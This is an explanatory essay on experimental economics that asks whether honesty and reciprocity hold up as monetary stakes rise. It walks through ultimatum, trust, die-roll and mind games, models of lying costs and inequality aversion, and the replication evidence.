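# Whether human honesty and reciprocity erode as experimental stakes grow

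## How stakes, honesty and reciprocity are measured

Experimental economists study honesty, fairness and trust by offering people real money and a choice in which acting decently means giving up some of it. A participant might earn more by misreporting a die roll, or might have to give up a payment to punish a stranger for a stingy offer. Many participants choose the decent option, although economists assumed for decades, for simplicity, that people would take the money. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries reported a random outcome that the experimenter could not see. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

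The sums in those studies were small, from a few cents up to $50. Someone who declines to lie for two dollars may not find two dollars worth the discomfort. It is therefore unclear whether people behave the same way when the stakes (the money they can gain or lose by the choice) grow to weeks or months of income.

### Two reasons for good conduct

Whether honesty and reciprocity erode as stakes grow depends partly on why people behave well. One reason is strategic cooperation, in which people behave well for the sake of later benefits, because the other party will come back, talk to others or retaliate. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, analyse informal agreements that no court can enforce. In their analysis, such an agreement lasts only if the short-run value of breaking it stays below the long-run value of the relationship.

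Suppose a relationship is worth 10 to a person in each future period, and the person discounts each period by a factor of 0.9, so that 10 next period counts as 9 today, 10 in the period after as 8.1, and so on. The whole future is then worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

If cheating ends the relationship, the person can resist a temptation of 50 and give in to one of 500 without any change in character. A less patient person, who discounts at 0.5, values the same future at 10 and would cheat for 50.

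An internalised norm is a rule that people follow even when breaking it would benefit them and nobody could find out or retaliate. Following it does not depend on the value of future dealings, so there is no sum like the 90 above at which it must fail. A large enough gain may still outweigh it. Someone who finds telling a lie as bad as losing $20 will lie for $21, and economists call that $20 the person's lying cost. Researchers can only find out how high lying costs run, and whether some people's have any upper limit, by raising the stakes.

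In daily life, a shopkeeper who gives correct change may be honest or may want the customer to come back. Experimenters separate these motives with a one-shot game, which two strangers play once, so that no future reward or punishment depends on the choice. Ashraf (2006) points out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that being trustworthy in such a game never earns a player money. This method works only to the extent that participants believe their choices have no later consequences. Someone who half suspects that the experimenter is watching still has a strategic reason to behave well, and probably a stronger one when the stakes are unusually high.

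### Games of division and trust

In the ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder learn the size of a pot, and the proposer suggests how to divide it. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresaw this would keep almost everything. But according to Cameron's summary of American games for $10 to $15, in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers often offer as much as 40 percent, and responders frequently reject small offers. Turning down $2 from a pot of $10 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. Since the two will not meet again, refusing cannot earn the responder better treatment later, so researchers read it as negative reciprocity, a willingness to pay to punish unfairness.

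The proposer's offer is harder to interpret, because a generous offer can come from fairness or from fear of a refusal. The dictator game removes that fear by letting one player divide the money while the other has no say. If the same population offers 40 percent as proposers and gives 25 percent as dictators, fear of refusal probably explains a good part of the proposers' generosity.

Measuring positive reciprocity, the costly repayment of kind treatment, requires a game in which one player is kind first. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) devised the trust game for this purpose in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Its design rules out reputation from repeated play, binding contracts and threats of punishment. Two players start with $10 each. The first may send any part of it to the second, the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much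 to send back. In an example from EconPort (2006), a teaching site for experimental economics, the first player sends all $10, so the trustee holds $40. Any return between $10 and $30 leaves both players at least as well off as at the start, but the trustee can also keep everything.

The amount sent measures trust, though it also reflects willingness to take risks, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. A trustee might also return money out of generosity. To check for that, experimenters can run a dictator game in which the second player has the same $40 but nobody entrusted it to them.

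Abeler and colleagues compare typical results from these games. Trustees give up 38 cents of each dollar on average, dictators 28 cents and ultimatum responders less than 16 cents. In a die-roll task with a top payment of one dollar, participants forgo 38 cents. These figures are not a ranking of virtues, because a completely honest group in the die-roll task would forgo 50 cents, and the amount responders forgo depends on how many bad offers they receive.

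### Games of honesty

The sender-receiver game is the only standard honesty task with an obvious victim. Uri Gneezy introduced it in 2005, and *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) reproduces its payoffs. In one version, option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while option B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $5. Only the sender ever sees these payoffs. The sender tells the receiver which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then picks one. A sender who lies by saying B is better for the receiver gains $1 if the receiver believes it.

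An honest message might reflect a dislike of lying or just a reluctance to take a dollar from somebody else. Gneezy therefore ran a dictator version in which the first player chose between the same two options without sending a message. The dictator's choice took effect with a probability of 80 percent, because receivers had followed the message about that often. In this version 66 percent chose the option that favoured themselves, compared with 36 percent who lied to get it. Concern for the other player's payoff cannot explain this gap of 30 points. The measure has one known flaw, which is that an honest message can be an attempt to mislead. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, cite evidence that some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver not to believe it.

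Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, used a die-roll task with no second player. A participant rolls a die in private and types in the result. A report of one to five pays that number of Swiss francs and a six pays nothing, so honest reporters earn 2.5 francs on average. The experimenters stayed out of the room. Only the first roll counted, but they encouraged participants to roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so that the face left showing would not reveal the first roll. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi still conceded that some participants might have worried about detection.

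A coin-flip task works the same way but has only two outcomes, one of which wins a prize. In a die-roll task, someone who rolled a two can claim a four and feel only slightly dishonest, whereas someone whose coin lands on the losing side must either tell the truth or claim the whole prize. The methods blog Data Colada notes that Gerlach and colleagues count every task with two possible outcomes as a coin flip, even if the participant rolls a die.

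In all these tasks a physical event took place, and a nervous participant can imagine a hidden camera recording it. In the mind game, a camera could not expose a lie because it depends on a number the participant has only thought of. Kajackaite (2016), in *Economics of Ethical and Prosocial Behavior*, describes a version designed with Gneezy in which the participant thinks of a number from one to six, then rolls a die and says whether the two matched. "Yes" earns a prize and "no" earns nothing. In the comparison game the participant reports the roll, and a five earns the prize. An honest person wins one time in six in either game, so a difference in the rate of winning claims points to exposure concern, the wish not to be seen or suspected as a liar. Kajackaite and Gneezy ran both games with prizes of $1, $5, $20 and $50.

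In the mind game, nobody can prove that a player cheated, but a "yes" can still look suspicious because an honest player would say it only one time in six on average. Jiang (2013) found in *Cheating in Mind Games* that changing the order of the game's steps changed how much people cheated, even though nobody could enforce either order.

### Reading lies from a group

Apart from the sender-receiver game, these tasks do not usually reveal who lied, so experimenters compare a group's reports with those expected from an honest group. If 600 people each roll a die once, with higher faces paying more, about 100 should claim each face if everyone is honest. If 50 claim the lowest face and 200 claim the highest, some of them almost certainly lied.

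Suppose 600 people roll a die and report the result for payment, with 50 reporting the lowest-paying face and 200 the highest. Nobody gains by faking the lowest payoff, so those 50 are presumably honest. Honest people roll every face equally often, so there are about 6 × 50 = 300 of them. The highest face has 100 more claims than chance predicts. People who always claim the maximum would have rolled it one time in six anyway, so the excess comes from the other five-sixths of them, which means there are at most 100 × 6/5 = 120 such people. The remaining 180 inflated their reports but did not always claim the maximum. By this reasoning, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi put the honest share of their main sample at about 39 percent and the share of full liars at about a fifth. Both figures are upper limits, and the first assumes that people do not lie to their own disadvantage. That assumption looks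 safe, because no participant lied downwards when Abeler and colleagues ran a version in which the computer recorded the true draw.

To compare tasks with different payoffs, Abeler and colleagues convert each result into a standardised report. Zero is what honest reporting would earn on average, and 1 means that everybody claims the top payoff. For results above the honest average the formula is

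standardised report = (average claim − honest average) / (highest possible claim − honest average).

When a group's mean claim is below the honest average, the denominator is the distance from that average to the lowest claim, so the lowest possible score is −1. For a six-sided die that pays its face value, the honest average is 3.5, and a group with a mean claim of 4.24 scores (4.24 − 3.5) / (6 − 3.5), or about 0.30. If 75 percent of participants claim the winning side of a coin flip, the score is (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.50.

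Groups that lie in very different ways can get almost the same score, so a score of 0.30 does not necessarily mean that 30 percent of the group lied. If 30 percent always claim a six and the rest are honest, the mean claim is 4.25 and the score is 0.30. If everyone adds one to any roll below six, the mean is 4.33 and the score is 0.33. For this reason, Abeler and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how much of the available money people did not claim, and say that counting liars takes further assumptions.

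Chance also adds error. The mean of 100 honest rolls has a standard error of about 0.17, or 0.07 on the standardised scale. With 20 rolls, the standardised figure is 0.15, so a score of 0.30 from 20 people is only about two standard errors from complete honesty. The problem is worse in studies of stakes because they compare two noisy groups. Kajackaite's experiments had 75 participants for each game and prize, and with groups of that size a real difference of several percentage points can easily go unnoticed.

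### Absolute and relative stakes

Raising the stakes is expensive, and the cheaper methods are poor substitutes. Experimenters can ask people to imagine a large sum, but when Cameron did this in the ultimatum game, responders rejected significantly more offers than they did with real money. Experimenters can also announce a large pot and pay only a few randomly chosen participants. Cameron mentions an earlier study that did this, in which the average expected payoff was still only $10, and participants may well treat such a game as a $10 game.

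The other solution is to run the experiment where money buys more. Cameron ran the ultimatum game in 1994 with students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, a country whose output per head was then $670 a year, less than 3 percent of the American figure. Thirty-seven pairs played for the largest pot, 200,000 rupiah, which was about three times what a participant spent in a month. At the exchange rate of the time, those pots totaled roughly $3,400, which an ordinary research grant can cover. The same multiple of monthly spending in the United States would have cost about thirty times as much. Later researchers did the same with a trust game in rural Bangladesh and an ultimatum game in India whose pots were worth up to about a year's income.

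A stake can be measured in absolute or relative terms. An absolute stake is an amount of money, converted at the exchange rate or by purchasing power. A relative stake is that amount compared with what the participant earns or spends. Cameron's largest pot was a little under $100 at the exchange rate, about the same as the largest pot Hoffman, McCabe and Smith used in an earlier ultimatum experiment. It was worth about $400 in purchasing power and was equal to three months of the students' living costs. Abeler and colleagues convert payoffs by purchasing power, so the 500-fold range in their data is a range of absolute stakes and does not show how people would respond to a sum that is large relative to their income.

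The pot is also larger than what most players have at stake. A responder who refuses an offer of 20 percent of Cameron's largest pot loses 40,000 rupiah, or about eighteen days' spending. Refusing 20 percent of the smallest pot, which is 5,000 rupiah, loses them less than half a day's spending. In a die-roll task, the stake also depends on the roll. At a dollar per point, someone who rolled a one can gain $5 by lying, while someone who rolled a five can gain only $1.

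Moving an experiment abroad changes the participants as well as the money, so comparing rich Americans playing for small sums with poor Indonesians playing for large ones would not isolate the effect of stakes. Cameron therefore had every real-money group play a first round for 5,000 rupiah, then raised the pot for some groups and left it unchanged for one. The group with the unchanged pot showed how much behaviour shifted through practice alone. In the first round, the Indonesian offers did not differ significantly from those in American $10 games.

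## The view that a large enough temptation wins

The economic case for expecting honesty to erode begins with Becker's theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, traces the idea to a day when he was late to examine a student. He weighed the price of a car park against the likelihood and size of a fine, and parked illegally.

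Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, a theft that yields $100 with a one-in-ten chance of a $500 fine is worth 0.1 × (100 − 500) + 0.9 × 100 = $50. If the loot doubles and nothing else changes, the theft is worth $150. A person who could earn $80 by legal work in the same time would turn down the smaller theft and commit the larger one.

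In a private die roll the chance of conviction is close to zero, so punishment cannot explain why participants leave money unclaimed. Becker's formula allows guilt as an explanation, because a footnote defines Y as income "monetary plus psychic", and guilt can count as negative psychic income. In his Nobel lecture, Becker goes further and accepts that many people refrain from profitable crimes even when nobody could catch them, but he adds that police and jails would be unnecessary if such attitudes always prevailed.

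Becker calls the approach "a method of analysis, not an assumption about particular motivations". It does not by itself imply that everyone has a price, since a person with unlimited guilt could also be maximising utility. To conclude that a large enough temptation wins, one must also assume that a finite sum would offset most people's guilt and that this sum rises less than the gain does.

### A price for each lie

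In the simplest version of the view, each person has a fixed lying cost and lies whenever the gain exceeds it. Suppose lying costs are spread evenly across a population from $0 to $100. Then 5 percent of people lie for a gain of $5, 50 percent lie for $50, and everyone lies for more than $100.

If people's reluctance to lie applies separately to each lie, it also matters whether a temptation comes all at once or in small parts. In the population above, one lie worth $50 tempts half the people, while fifty separate lies worth $1 each tempt only 1 percent. *Fairness in Repeated Games* has a related result for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Players who care about fairness can keep cooperating through a long series of these games, even when the total at stake is large, if each round is worth very little.

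Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, borrows an example from Dawes and Thaler. Farmers around Ithaca, New York, leave vegetables on a roadside table and trust that enough customers will pay. They attach the cash box to the table and use one with only a narrow slit, because they also expect that somebody would take the money if it were easy. The example supports a modest form of the view, in which more people give in as the prize grows. It is weaker evidence that everybody would eventually give in, because a single thief among many customers would be reason enough to secure the box.

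Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim (2017), in *Large Stakes and Little Honesty?*, conjecture that honesty is a "normal good" and that people therefore buy less of it when it costs more. The price of honesty here is the money a person gives up by telling the truth. Textbooks instead define a normal good as one that people buy more of when they become richer. If an ordinary purchase meets that definition, people also buy less of it when its price rises.

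In some games, however, larger stakes raise a player's income without raising the price of generosity. In the dictator game, giving away one dollar costs the dictator one dollar, whether the pot is $10 or $1,000. If generosity is a normal good, the dictator should give more dollars from the bigger pot, but the share given could rise or fall. Cameron notes a similar ambiguity in a bargaining model by Bolton, where the effect of stakes depends partly on whether fairness is a normal good or an inferior one, which people buy less of as they get richer.

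Leibbrandt and colleagues also summarise earlier models of lying, which disagree about how aversion to lying varies between people. In 1992, Koford and Penno assumed two types of people: an ethical type who never lies, however large the gain, and an economic type who lies whenever it pays. In such a population, raising the prize from a dollar to a year's income would not change how many people lie. In 2013, Gibson, Tanner and Wagner allowed for people in between, who are honest when honesty means giving up little money.

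### Anger with an upper limit

A similar argument applies to punishing unfairness. Rabin starts from three regularities: people sacrifice to help those who are kind to them, sacrifice to hurt those who are unkind, and do less of both as the sacrifice grows. He expects most responders in an ultimatum game to refuse 10 cents out of $1, but the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million, which is the same share. His argument rests mainly on intuition. He cites one experiment from 1970 that partly confirmed the third regularity, and concedes that the $10 million game would be hard to finance.

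In Rabin's model, a player's utility is the money received plus a fairness term. This term depends on how kind each player is to the other, and the measure of kindness has a fixed minimum and maximum. Money has no maximum, so a large enough payoff outweighs fairness. Rabin's full formulas also depend on what each player believes about the other's intentions, but a simpler formula can show the effect of the limit on fairness.

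Suppose a proposer offers a share s of a pot M. The responder is angry at any offer below half, and taking revenge is worth k(1 − 2s) dollars. That comes to k dollars if the offer is nothing and to zero if the offer is an equal split. Refusing costs the responder the offer itself, sM, so the responder refuses when

sM < k(1 − 2s), which rearranges to s < k / (M + 2k).

If k = $10, the responder refuses any offer below a third (10/30) of a $10 pot, about 8 percent of a $100 pot, or about 1 percent of a $1,000 pot. In dollars, this threshold rises from $3.33 to $8.33 to $9.80, but it never reaches $10, because revenge is never worth more than that to the responder.

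Rabin expects more people to refuse 10 cents out of $10 million than 10 cents out of $1. The formula fits this case too, although the case might seem to contradict the view. Refusing costs 10 cents in both games, but the offer from the larger pot is more insulting. The price of refusing is what matters to the responder, and a larger pot raises that price only if the offer grows with it. Telser's *The Ultimatum Game and the Law of Demand* (1995) explains ultimatum results in the same way and reports that the explanation fits the salaries of major league baseball players under the old reserve clause, which tied a player to one club.

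The same limit applies to kindness. In one of Rabin's examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma earn 4X each if both cooperate, but a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 6X, a gain of 2X. In Rabin's model, repaying the partner's kindness is worth 1/2 unit whatever the size of X, so mutual cooperation can last only if 2X is below 1/2, or X is below 1/4. If trustees are like these players, they should return money readily when the sums are small and keep it when the sums are large.

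All of this depends on the ceiling. If anger worth $10 at a $10 pot grew to $1,000 at a $1,000 pot, the threshold would be 1,000/3,000, and the responder would still refuse anything below a third. Inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs that grows with the money gap between the players, has this effect. Rabin himself writes that it is not clear that fairness makes little difference when the stakes are large, and he mentions anecdotal evidence that people give up substantial amounts to reward kindness or punish unkindness.

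### Small stakes in the laboratory

Proponents of this view argue that people behave well in many experiments because the experimenters paid too little. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, give the best-known version of this argument. They treat a person's utility as the sum of wealth and a moral payoff, which depends on how much the action harms others, how strong the social norm against it is and how closely other people are watching. Their example is a traveller who tips in a restaurant and will never return. The tip costs money but spares the traveller the discomfort of leaving nothing.

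When the money is trivial, people's choices depend almost entirely on the moral payoff, so a $1 prize cannot distinguish people who would lie for $5 from people who would lie only for $5,000. The same amount can also be trivial for one group but not for another. Levitt and List discuss a trust game in which Costa Rican chief executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than students. This may reflect a real difference in character, but Levitt and List point out that the stakes may also have been so low for the executives that behaving well cost them almost nothing.

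Levitt and List object to applying small-stakes results to decisions involving far more money. Doing so would probably overstate how much people care about others, and close observation by an experimenter would add to the overstatement. They do not dismiss small-stakes results altogether, since people make small transactions every day.

Their claim about stakes is also milder than the view's name suggests. They expect wealth to matter more relative to fairness as stakes rise, "although this need not always be the case", and unlike Rabin, they allow that some concern for others may survive however high the stakes. One reason is that the moral penalty can grow with the stakes too. For example, people forgive shoplifting more easily than the embezzlement of millions.

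In the lying-cost model, whether a large enough gain leads a person to lie depends on how fast the cost of lying grows with the gain. Suppose that a lie costs a person $20 plus 50 cents for every dollar gained. The person lies when the gain exceeds 20 + 0.5 × gain, which means any gain above $40, twice the threshold under a flat cost of $20. If the lie costs $20 plus a full dollar for every dollar gained, no gain is large enough. The disagreement with those who think norms hold at any stake is therefore about whether moral costs grow more slowly than the gain.

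Levitt and List call the evidence available in 2007 "only partially consistent" with their prediction. In one set of dictator games, raising the pot from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40 percent of the pot to 20 percent, although the dollar amount rose from $4 to $20. Another study found no perceptible difference between pots of $10 and $40.

### What would count against the view

The table sets out what the view implies for each game and which results would tell against it.

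| Game and player | Expected change as stakes rise | Result that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, responder | Accepts smaller percentages | Refuses the same percentages when refusal costs weeks of income |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | Unclear | None on its own |
| Dictator game | Gives a smaller share | Gives the same share of a very large pot |
| Trust game, trustee | Returns a smaller share | Returns the same share of a very large sum |
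| Die roll or coin flip | Standardised report climbs towards 1 | Standardised report stays level over a wide range of prizes |
| Mind game | Winning claims become more common | Winning claims stay level over a wide range of prizes |
| Sender-receiver game | Sends more false messages | Sends no more false messages when only the sender's gain grows |

Proposers are a poor test because they face a risk that responders do not. Suppose that responders always accept 40 percent and accept 20 percent nine times out of ten. The lower offer earns the proposer more on average, 72 percent of the pot against 60 percent. Many people would take that gamble with $10, but with $10,000 a cautious proposer may prefer a certain $6,000 to a 90 percent chance of $8,000. If responders become more accepting at high stakes, however, low offers also become safer, which gives proposers a reason to offer less. Cameron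 points out that Rabin's model makes no prediction about proposers in this game, although it predicts that responders stop refusing small offers once stakes are large enough.

In the sender-receiver game, the receiver's loss usually grows with the sender's gain. A sender who stays honest at high stakes may have an aversion to lying that no gain outweighs, or may feel worse about taking a large sum from someone than a small one. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by raising the sender's gain while holding the receiver's loss fixed.

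The view's weakness is that it does not specify how large a temptation must be to win. Rabin acknowledges that his model does not determine the relative power of fairness and money, or even give units for the payoffs. If people lie no more often for $50 than for $1, a defender can answthat those who stayed honest would lie only for more than $50. If lying does not increase at a month's income, the defender can answer that it would at a year's. Suppose that 40 percent of people would lie for less than $1 and the other 60 percent only for more than $1 million. No affordable experiment could distinguish this population from Koford and Penno's, in which the ethical type never lies.

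The view becomes testable once its defenders specify a range for k. In a game with a one-in-six chance of winning honestly, like the ones Kajackaite and Gneezy ran, one sixth of participants win without lying, and the rest lie if the prize exceeds their lying cost. If those costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the share of participants who claim to have won should rise from about 17.5 percent at $1 to about 58 percent at $50. With 75 people in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment would almost certainly detect a rise of 41 points. A flat result would rule out the even spread, though not the population with a gap between $1 and $1 million.

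Responders allow a similar check, because k can be estimated from their behaviour in a small game and tested in a larger one. Responders who refuse anything below a third of $10 have a k of $10, and should accept nearly everything above 1 percent of $1,000. If they instead refuse anything below 20 percent of $1,000, k would have to be about $333. Their anger may still have a limit, but if it grows from $10 to $333 as the pot grows a hundredfold, it is not the fixed sum the argument began with.

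## The view that internalised norms hold at any stake

Internalised norms could withstand rising stakes for three reasons. People may judge fairness by shares of the pot, so that an offer of 20 percent is as insulting in a large game as in a small one. They may feel worse about a bigger wrong, so that their discomfort grows as fast as the gain. And some people may follow a rule against lying without considering how much they could gain by breaking it. Only this last reason would imply honesty at every stake, and it is also the hardest to test.

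### Fairness as a share of the pot

Rabin's argument that large sums defeat fairness needs anger to have an upper limit. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model of inequality aversion, which has no such limit. In a game for two, a player who receives x while the other receives y has the utility

x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0),

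where a is the dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so b is never larger than a. They also keep b below 1, because someone with a b of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead.

Suppose a proposer offers a share s, less than half, of a pot M. A responder who accepts receives sM and ends up (1 − 2s)M behind the proposer. A refusal leaves both with nothing, which has a utility of zero. The responder therefore refuses when

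sM − a(1 − 2s)M < 0.

The pot multiplies both terms, so it cancels out, leaving

s < a / (1 + 2a).

A responder with an a of 0.5 refuses any offer below 25 percent of the pot, so they would turn down $2 from a pot of $10 and $2 million from a pot of $10 million. The threshold is 20 percent when a is one third and 30 percent when a is 0.75, and it stays below half however large a becomes. In the earlier formula, revenge was worth at most k dollars. Here k equals a × M, so it grows with the pot.

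The size of the pot does not change the model's prediction because it does not affect the price of punishment. A responder who refuses 25 percent gives up $1 for every $3 the proposer loses, in a game of any size. In the model, a player who is behind will sacrifice a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + a)/a dollars, which is $3 when a is 0.5.

This result assumes that the dislike doubles whenever the gap doubles, which Fehr and Schmidt concede "may not be fully realistic". If it grows with the square root of the gap instead, a responder who refuses anything below 25 percent of $10 would accept anything above about 3.4 percent of $1,000. Whether responders behave proportionally is thus a question for experiments. Fehr and Schmidt cite Cameron's games and two other sets with larger pots as evidence that the usual pattern of offers and refusals survives at fairly high stakes.

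Under the same assumption, the share a dictator gives does not depend on the size of the pot. A dictator with b above 0.5 splits any sum equally, and one with b below 0.5 keeps everything. Many dictators in experiments give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that for some people the dislike of being ahead is not linear, so the share those people give could change with the stakes.

A responder who keeps the same minimum acceptable offer at every stake may still abandon it in a different setting. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere in which several responders competed for one proposer's offer from a pot of 50 French francs. By the fifth and last round, 71 percent of responders had set their minimum at zero. Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain this without any change in preferences, because refusing an offer no longer prevents the inequality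 if another responder is going to accept.

The model also has no term for lying. A participant who rolls a die alone has no other player to compare payoffs with, so under the model they would claim the top payment. Proportional fairness may explain why ultimatum responders stay steady at high stakes, but it does not explain honesty.

### Cheating within the limits of self-respect

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, proposed that people want both the money and a good opinion of themselves. Many therefore cheat, but only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. Under this account, known as self-concept maintenance, larger stakes might not increase cheating, because a large theft is harder to excuse than a small one.

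The effect of higher stakes on honesty depends on what people find excusable. Suppose a test pays for each correct answer and participants report their own scores. Someone who can excuse two extra answers will claim two whether each pays $1 or $10, even though the money taken rises from $2 to $20. Someone who can excuse taking up to $5 will claim five extra answers at $1 each and none at $10. People may even become more honest as the sum grows. In one field experiment, they returned lost wallets more often when the wallets held more money.

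However, self-respect may not be a strict limit. If people weigh it against money, then a norm will hold at higher stakes only if the loss of self-respect from breaking it grows with the gain, as with any other moral deterrent.

Mazar, Amir and Ariely tested their account by reminding people of morality. They gave 229 participants 20 number grids and asked them to find two numbers in each that add up to exactly 10. Beforehand, some participants listed as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books from high school. Half the participants kept their worksheets and could therefore overstate their scores. Among these, the book group claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average and the Commandments group 2.77. Participants who handed in their worksheets solved about 3.1 after either list, so the reminder seemed to eliminate cheating.

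The stakes were tiny. Only two participants, drawn at random, received $10 for each grid they claimed, so an extra claim was worth about 9 cents on average.

The effect of the reminder did not replicate. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a protocol the original authors had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 participants in 19 of the laboratories. Among participants who could cheat, those who had listed the Ten Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. In the original study, the Commandments group had claimed 1.45 fewer. No laboratory found a reduction distinguishable from zero, and participants' religiousness made no significant difference. Verschuere and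 colleagues note that the original study was run more than ten years earlier at an elite university, and that no record survives of the other tasks its participants did.

The replication also found little cheating that a reminder could have reduced. After listing books, participants who could cheat claimed an average of only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, a difference that chance could explain. The gap rises to 0.56 if the group that handed in worksheets is credited only with answers that experimenters could verify. But that count may be too low, because some of those participants may have solved grids without circling the numbers, and the corresponding gap after the Commandments was even larger, at 0.83. The replication is therefore strong evidence against the Commandments as a remedy for cheating, but weaker evidence on whether people limit their cheating to protect their self-respect.

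The main evidence that internalised norms limit cheating is that many people cheat by less than they could, and this does not depend on moral reminders. In the die-roll experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, roughly two-fifths of participants were neither completely honest nor lying as much as possible. Gerlach and colleagues report that in tasks with number grids, usually few or no participants claim the maximum. They caution that a very high score on these tasks may look less believable than a six on a die, and that some false claims may be honest mistakes. A person who claims a four when a six pays more may also be trying to look honest to the experimenter rather than following a norm.

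### Honesty without a price

Both accounts so far allow some dishonesty. Koford and Penno (1992), in *Accounting, Principal-Agent Theory, and Self-Interested Behavior*, describe an ethical type who will not lie at any stake, because their lying cost is infinite, and an economic type whose lying cost is zero.

If only these two types existed, the share of honest people would stay the same as honesty became more expensive. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested this on 261 students, mostly from economics, finance and psychology courses in Zurich. Each student played a chief executive who had to announce the firm's earnings per share. The true figure was 31 cents, but the market expected 35. Announcing 35 was legal and always paid 1.50 Swiss francs, while announcing 31 paid between 0.30 and 1.50 francs. The market was a computer that accepted any announcement,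 so concern for another player could not explain an honest choice.

When lying paid more than telling the truth, 32 percent told the truth, but the share fell as the gain from lying grew. Some people evidently lie once the gain is large enough, and for a few of them less than 1.20 francs was enough. This rules out a population made up entirely of Koford and Penno's two types, but it does not rule out the ethical type itself. The share would also fall if a fifth of people never lied and the rest each required a different amount to lie.

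In such a mixed population, stakes affect only the people who would break the norm for a large enough gain. Results from a single level of stakes cannot show how many such people there are. Gibson and colleagues mention that Hurkens and Kartik found Gneezy's sender-receiver data also consistent with a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome.

Psychologists have studied the same possibility under other names. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca examined values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially money. They attributed these values to rules about which actions are permissible, and found in questionnaires that people who refused such trade-offs also tended to be indifferent to quantity, seeing one violation as being as bad as many. Philip Tetlock's related work on sacred values describes communities that treat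 a value as beyond comparison with money and react with outrage when somebody proposes a price. For a person who holds truthfulness in this way, a lie for $1 is as unacceptable as a lie for $1 million, whereas in the self-respect account the lie for $1 million is worse.

People lose no money by refusing a trade-off in a questionnaire, and they can be more principled with imaginary money, as Cameron's responders were. Gibson and colleagues provide a check, because they compared how strongly participants held truthfulness as a protected value with the choices they made for real money. The strength of this value helped to explain who told the truth, whereas general tendencies towards self-deception and impression management did not. However, the most that anyone gave up for honesty in a single choice was 1.20 francs, so the comparison cannot show whether people who call honesty priceless would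 still tell the truth if offered a large sum to lie.

### Where the predictions differ

A level result in one game can support one of these explanations without supporting the others.

| Explanation | Ultimatum responder, larger pot | Private die roll, larger prize | Honest at every stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness concerns shares | Refuses the same percentages | No reason for honesty | No |
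| Discomfort grows with the wrong | Depends on how fast anger grows | Limited cheating, level or falling | No; allows small lies, and large ones if discomfort lags behind the gain |
| Honesty is a rule without a price | No prediction | One group stays honest; the others may lie more | Yes, for that group |

If some people never lie at any stake, there is a limit to how much dishonesty a prize can produce, and experiments with large prizes can test this. Suppose that 30 percent of participants never lie and that a huge prize leads everyone else to claim the top payoff. On the standardised report, the honest 30 percent average 0 and the others score 1, so the group averages 0.70. Apart from chance variation, no prize can push the average higher. In a coin-flip task, the equivalent ceiling is 85 percent claiming the winning side, because half of the honest participants win by chance.

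If a group scores 0.90, at most about 10 percent of its members can be unconditionally honest. At a score of 0.30, the limit is about 70 percent, but many of those people might lie for a larger prize. Raising the prize can therefore lower the limit on how many people are unconditionally honest, but it cannot prove that anyone is.

### The untested ten million dollars

Critics of the view that some people would not lie for any amount of money object that nobody has offered a rule-follower ten million dollars to do so. Experimenters have limited budgets, so they can never show that a person would refuse every possible sum.

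Defenders of this view can reply that nobody has seen these people accept ten million dollars to break a norm either, and that the critics' view is just as untestable until they specify how much money would be enough. The disagreement hardly matters for most purposes, because few people will ever receive such an offer.

The more useful reply is to look at how honesty changes across the stakes that experimenters can afford. If honesty keeps falling as the prize grows, the critics have the better forecast for ten million dollars. If it falls at first and then stays level over a wide range of prizes, the participants who are still honest probably either wouldn't cheat for any sum or would do so only for a very large one.

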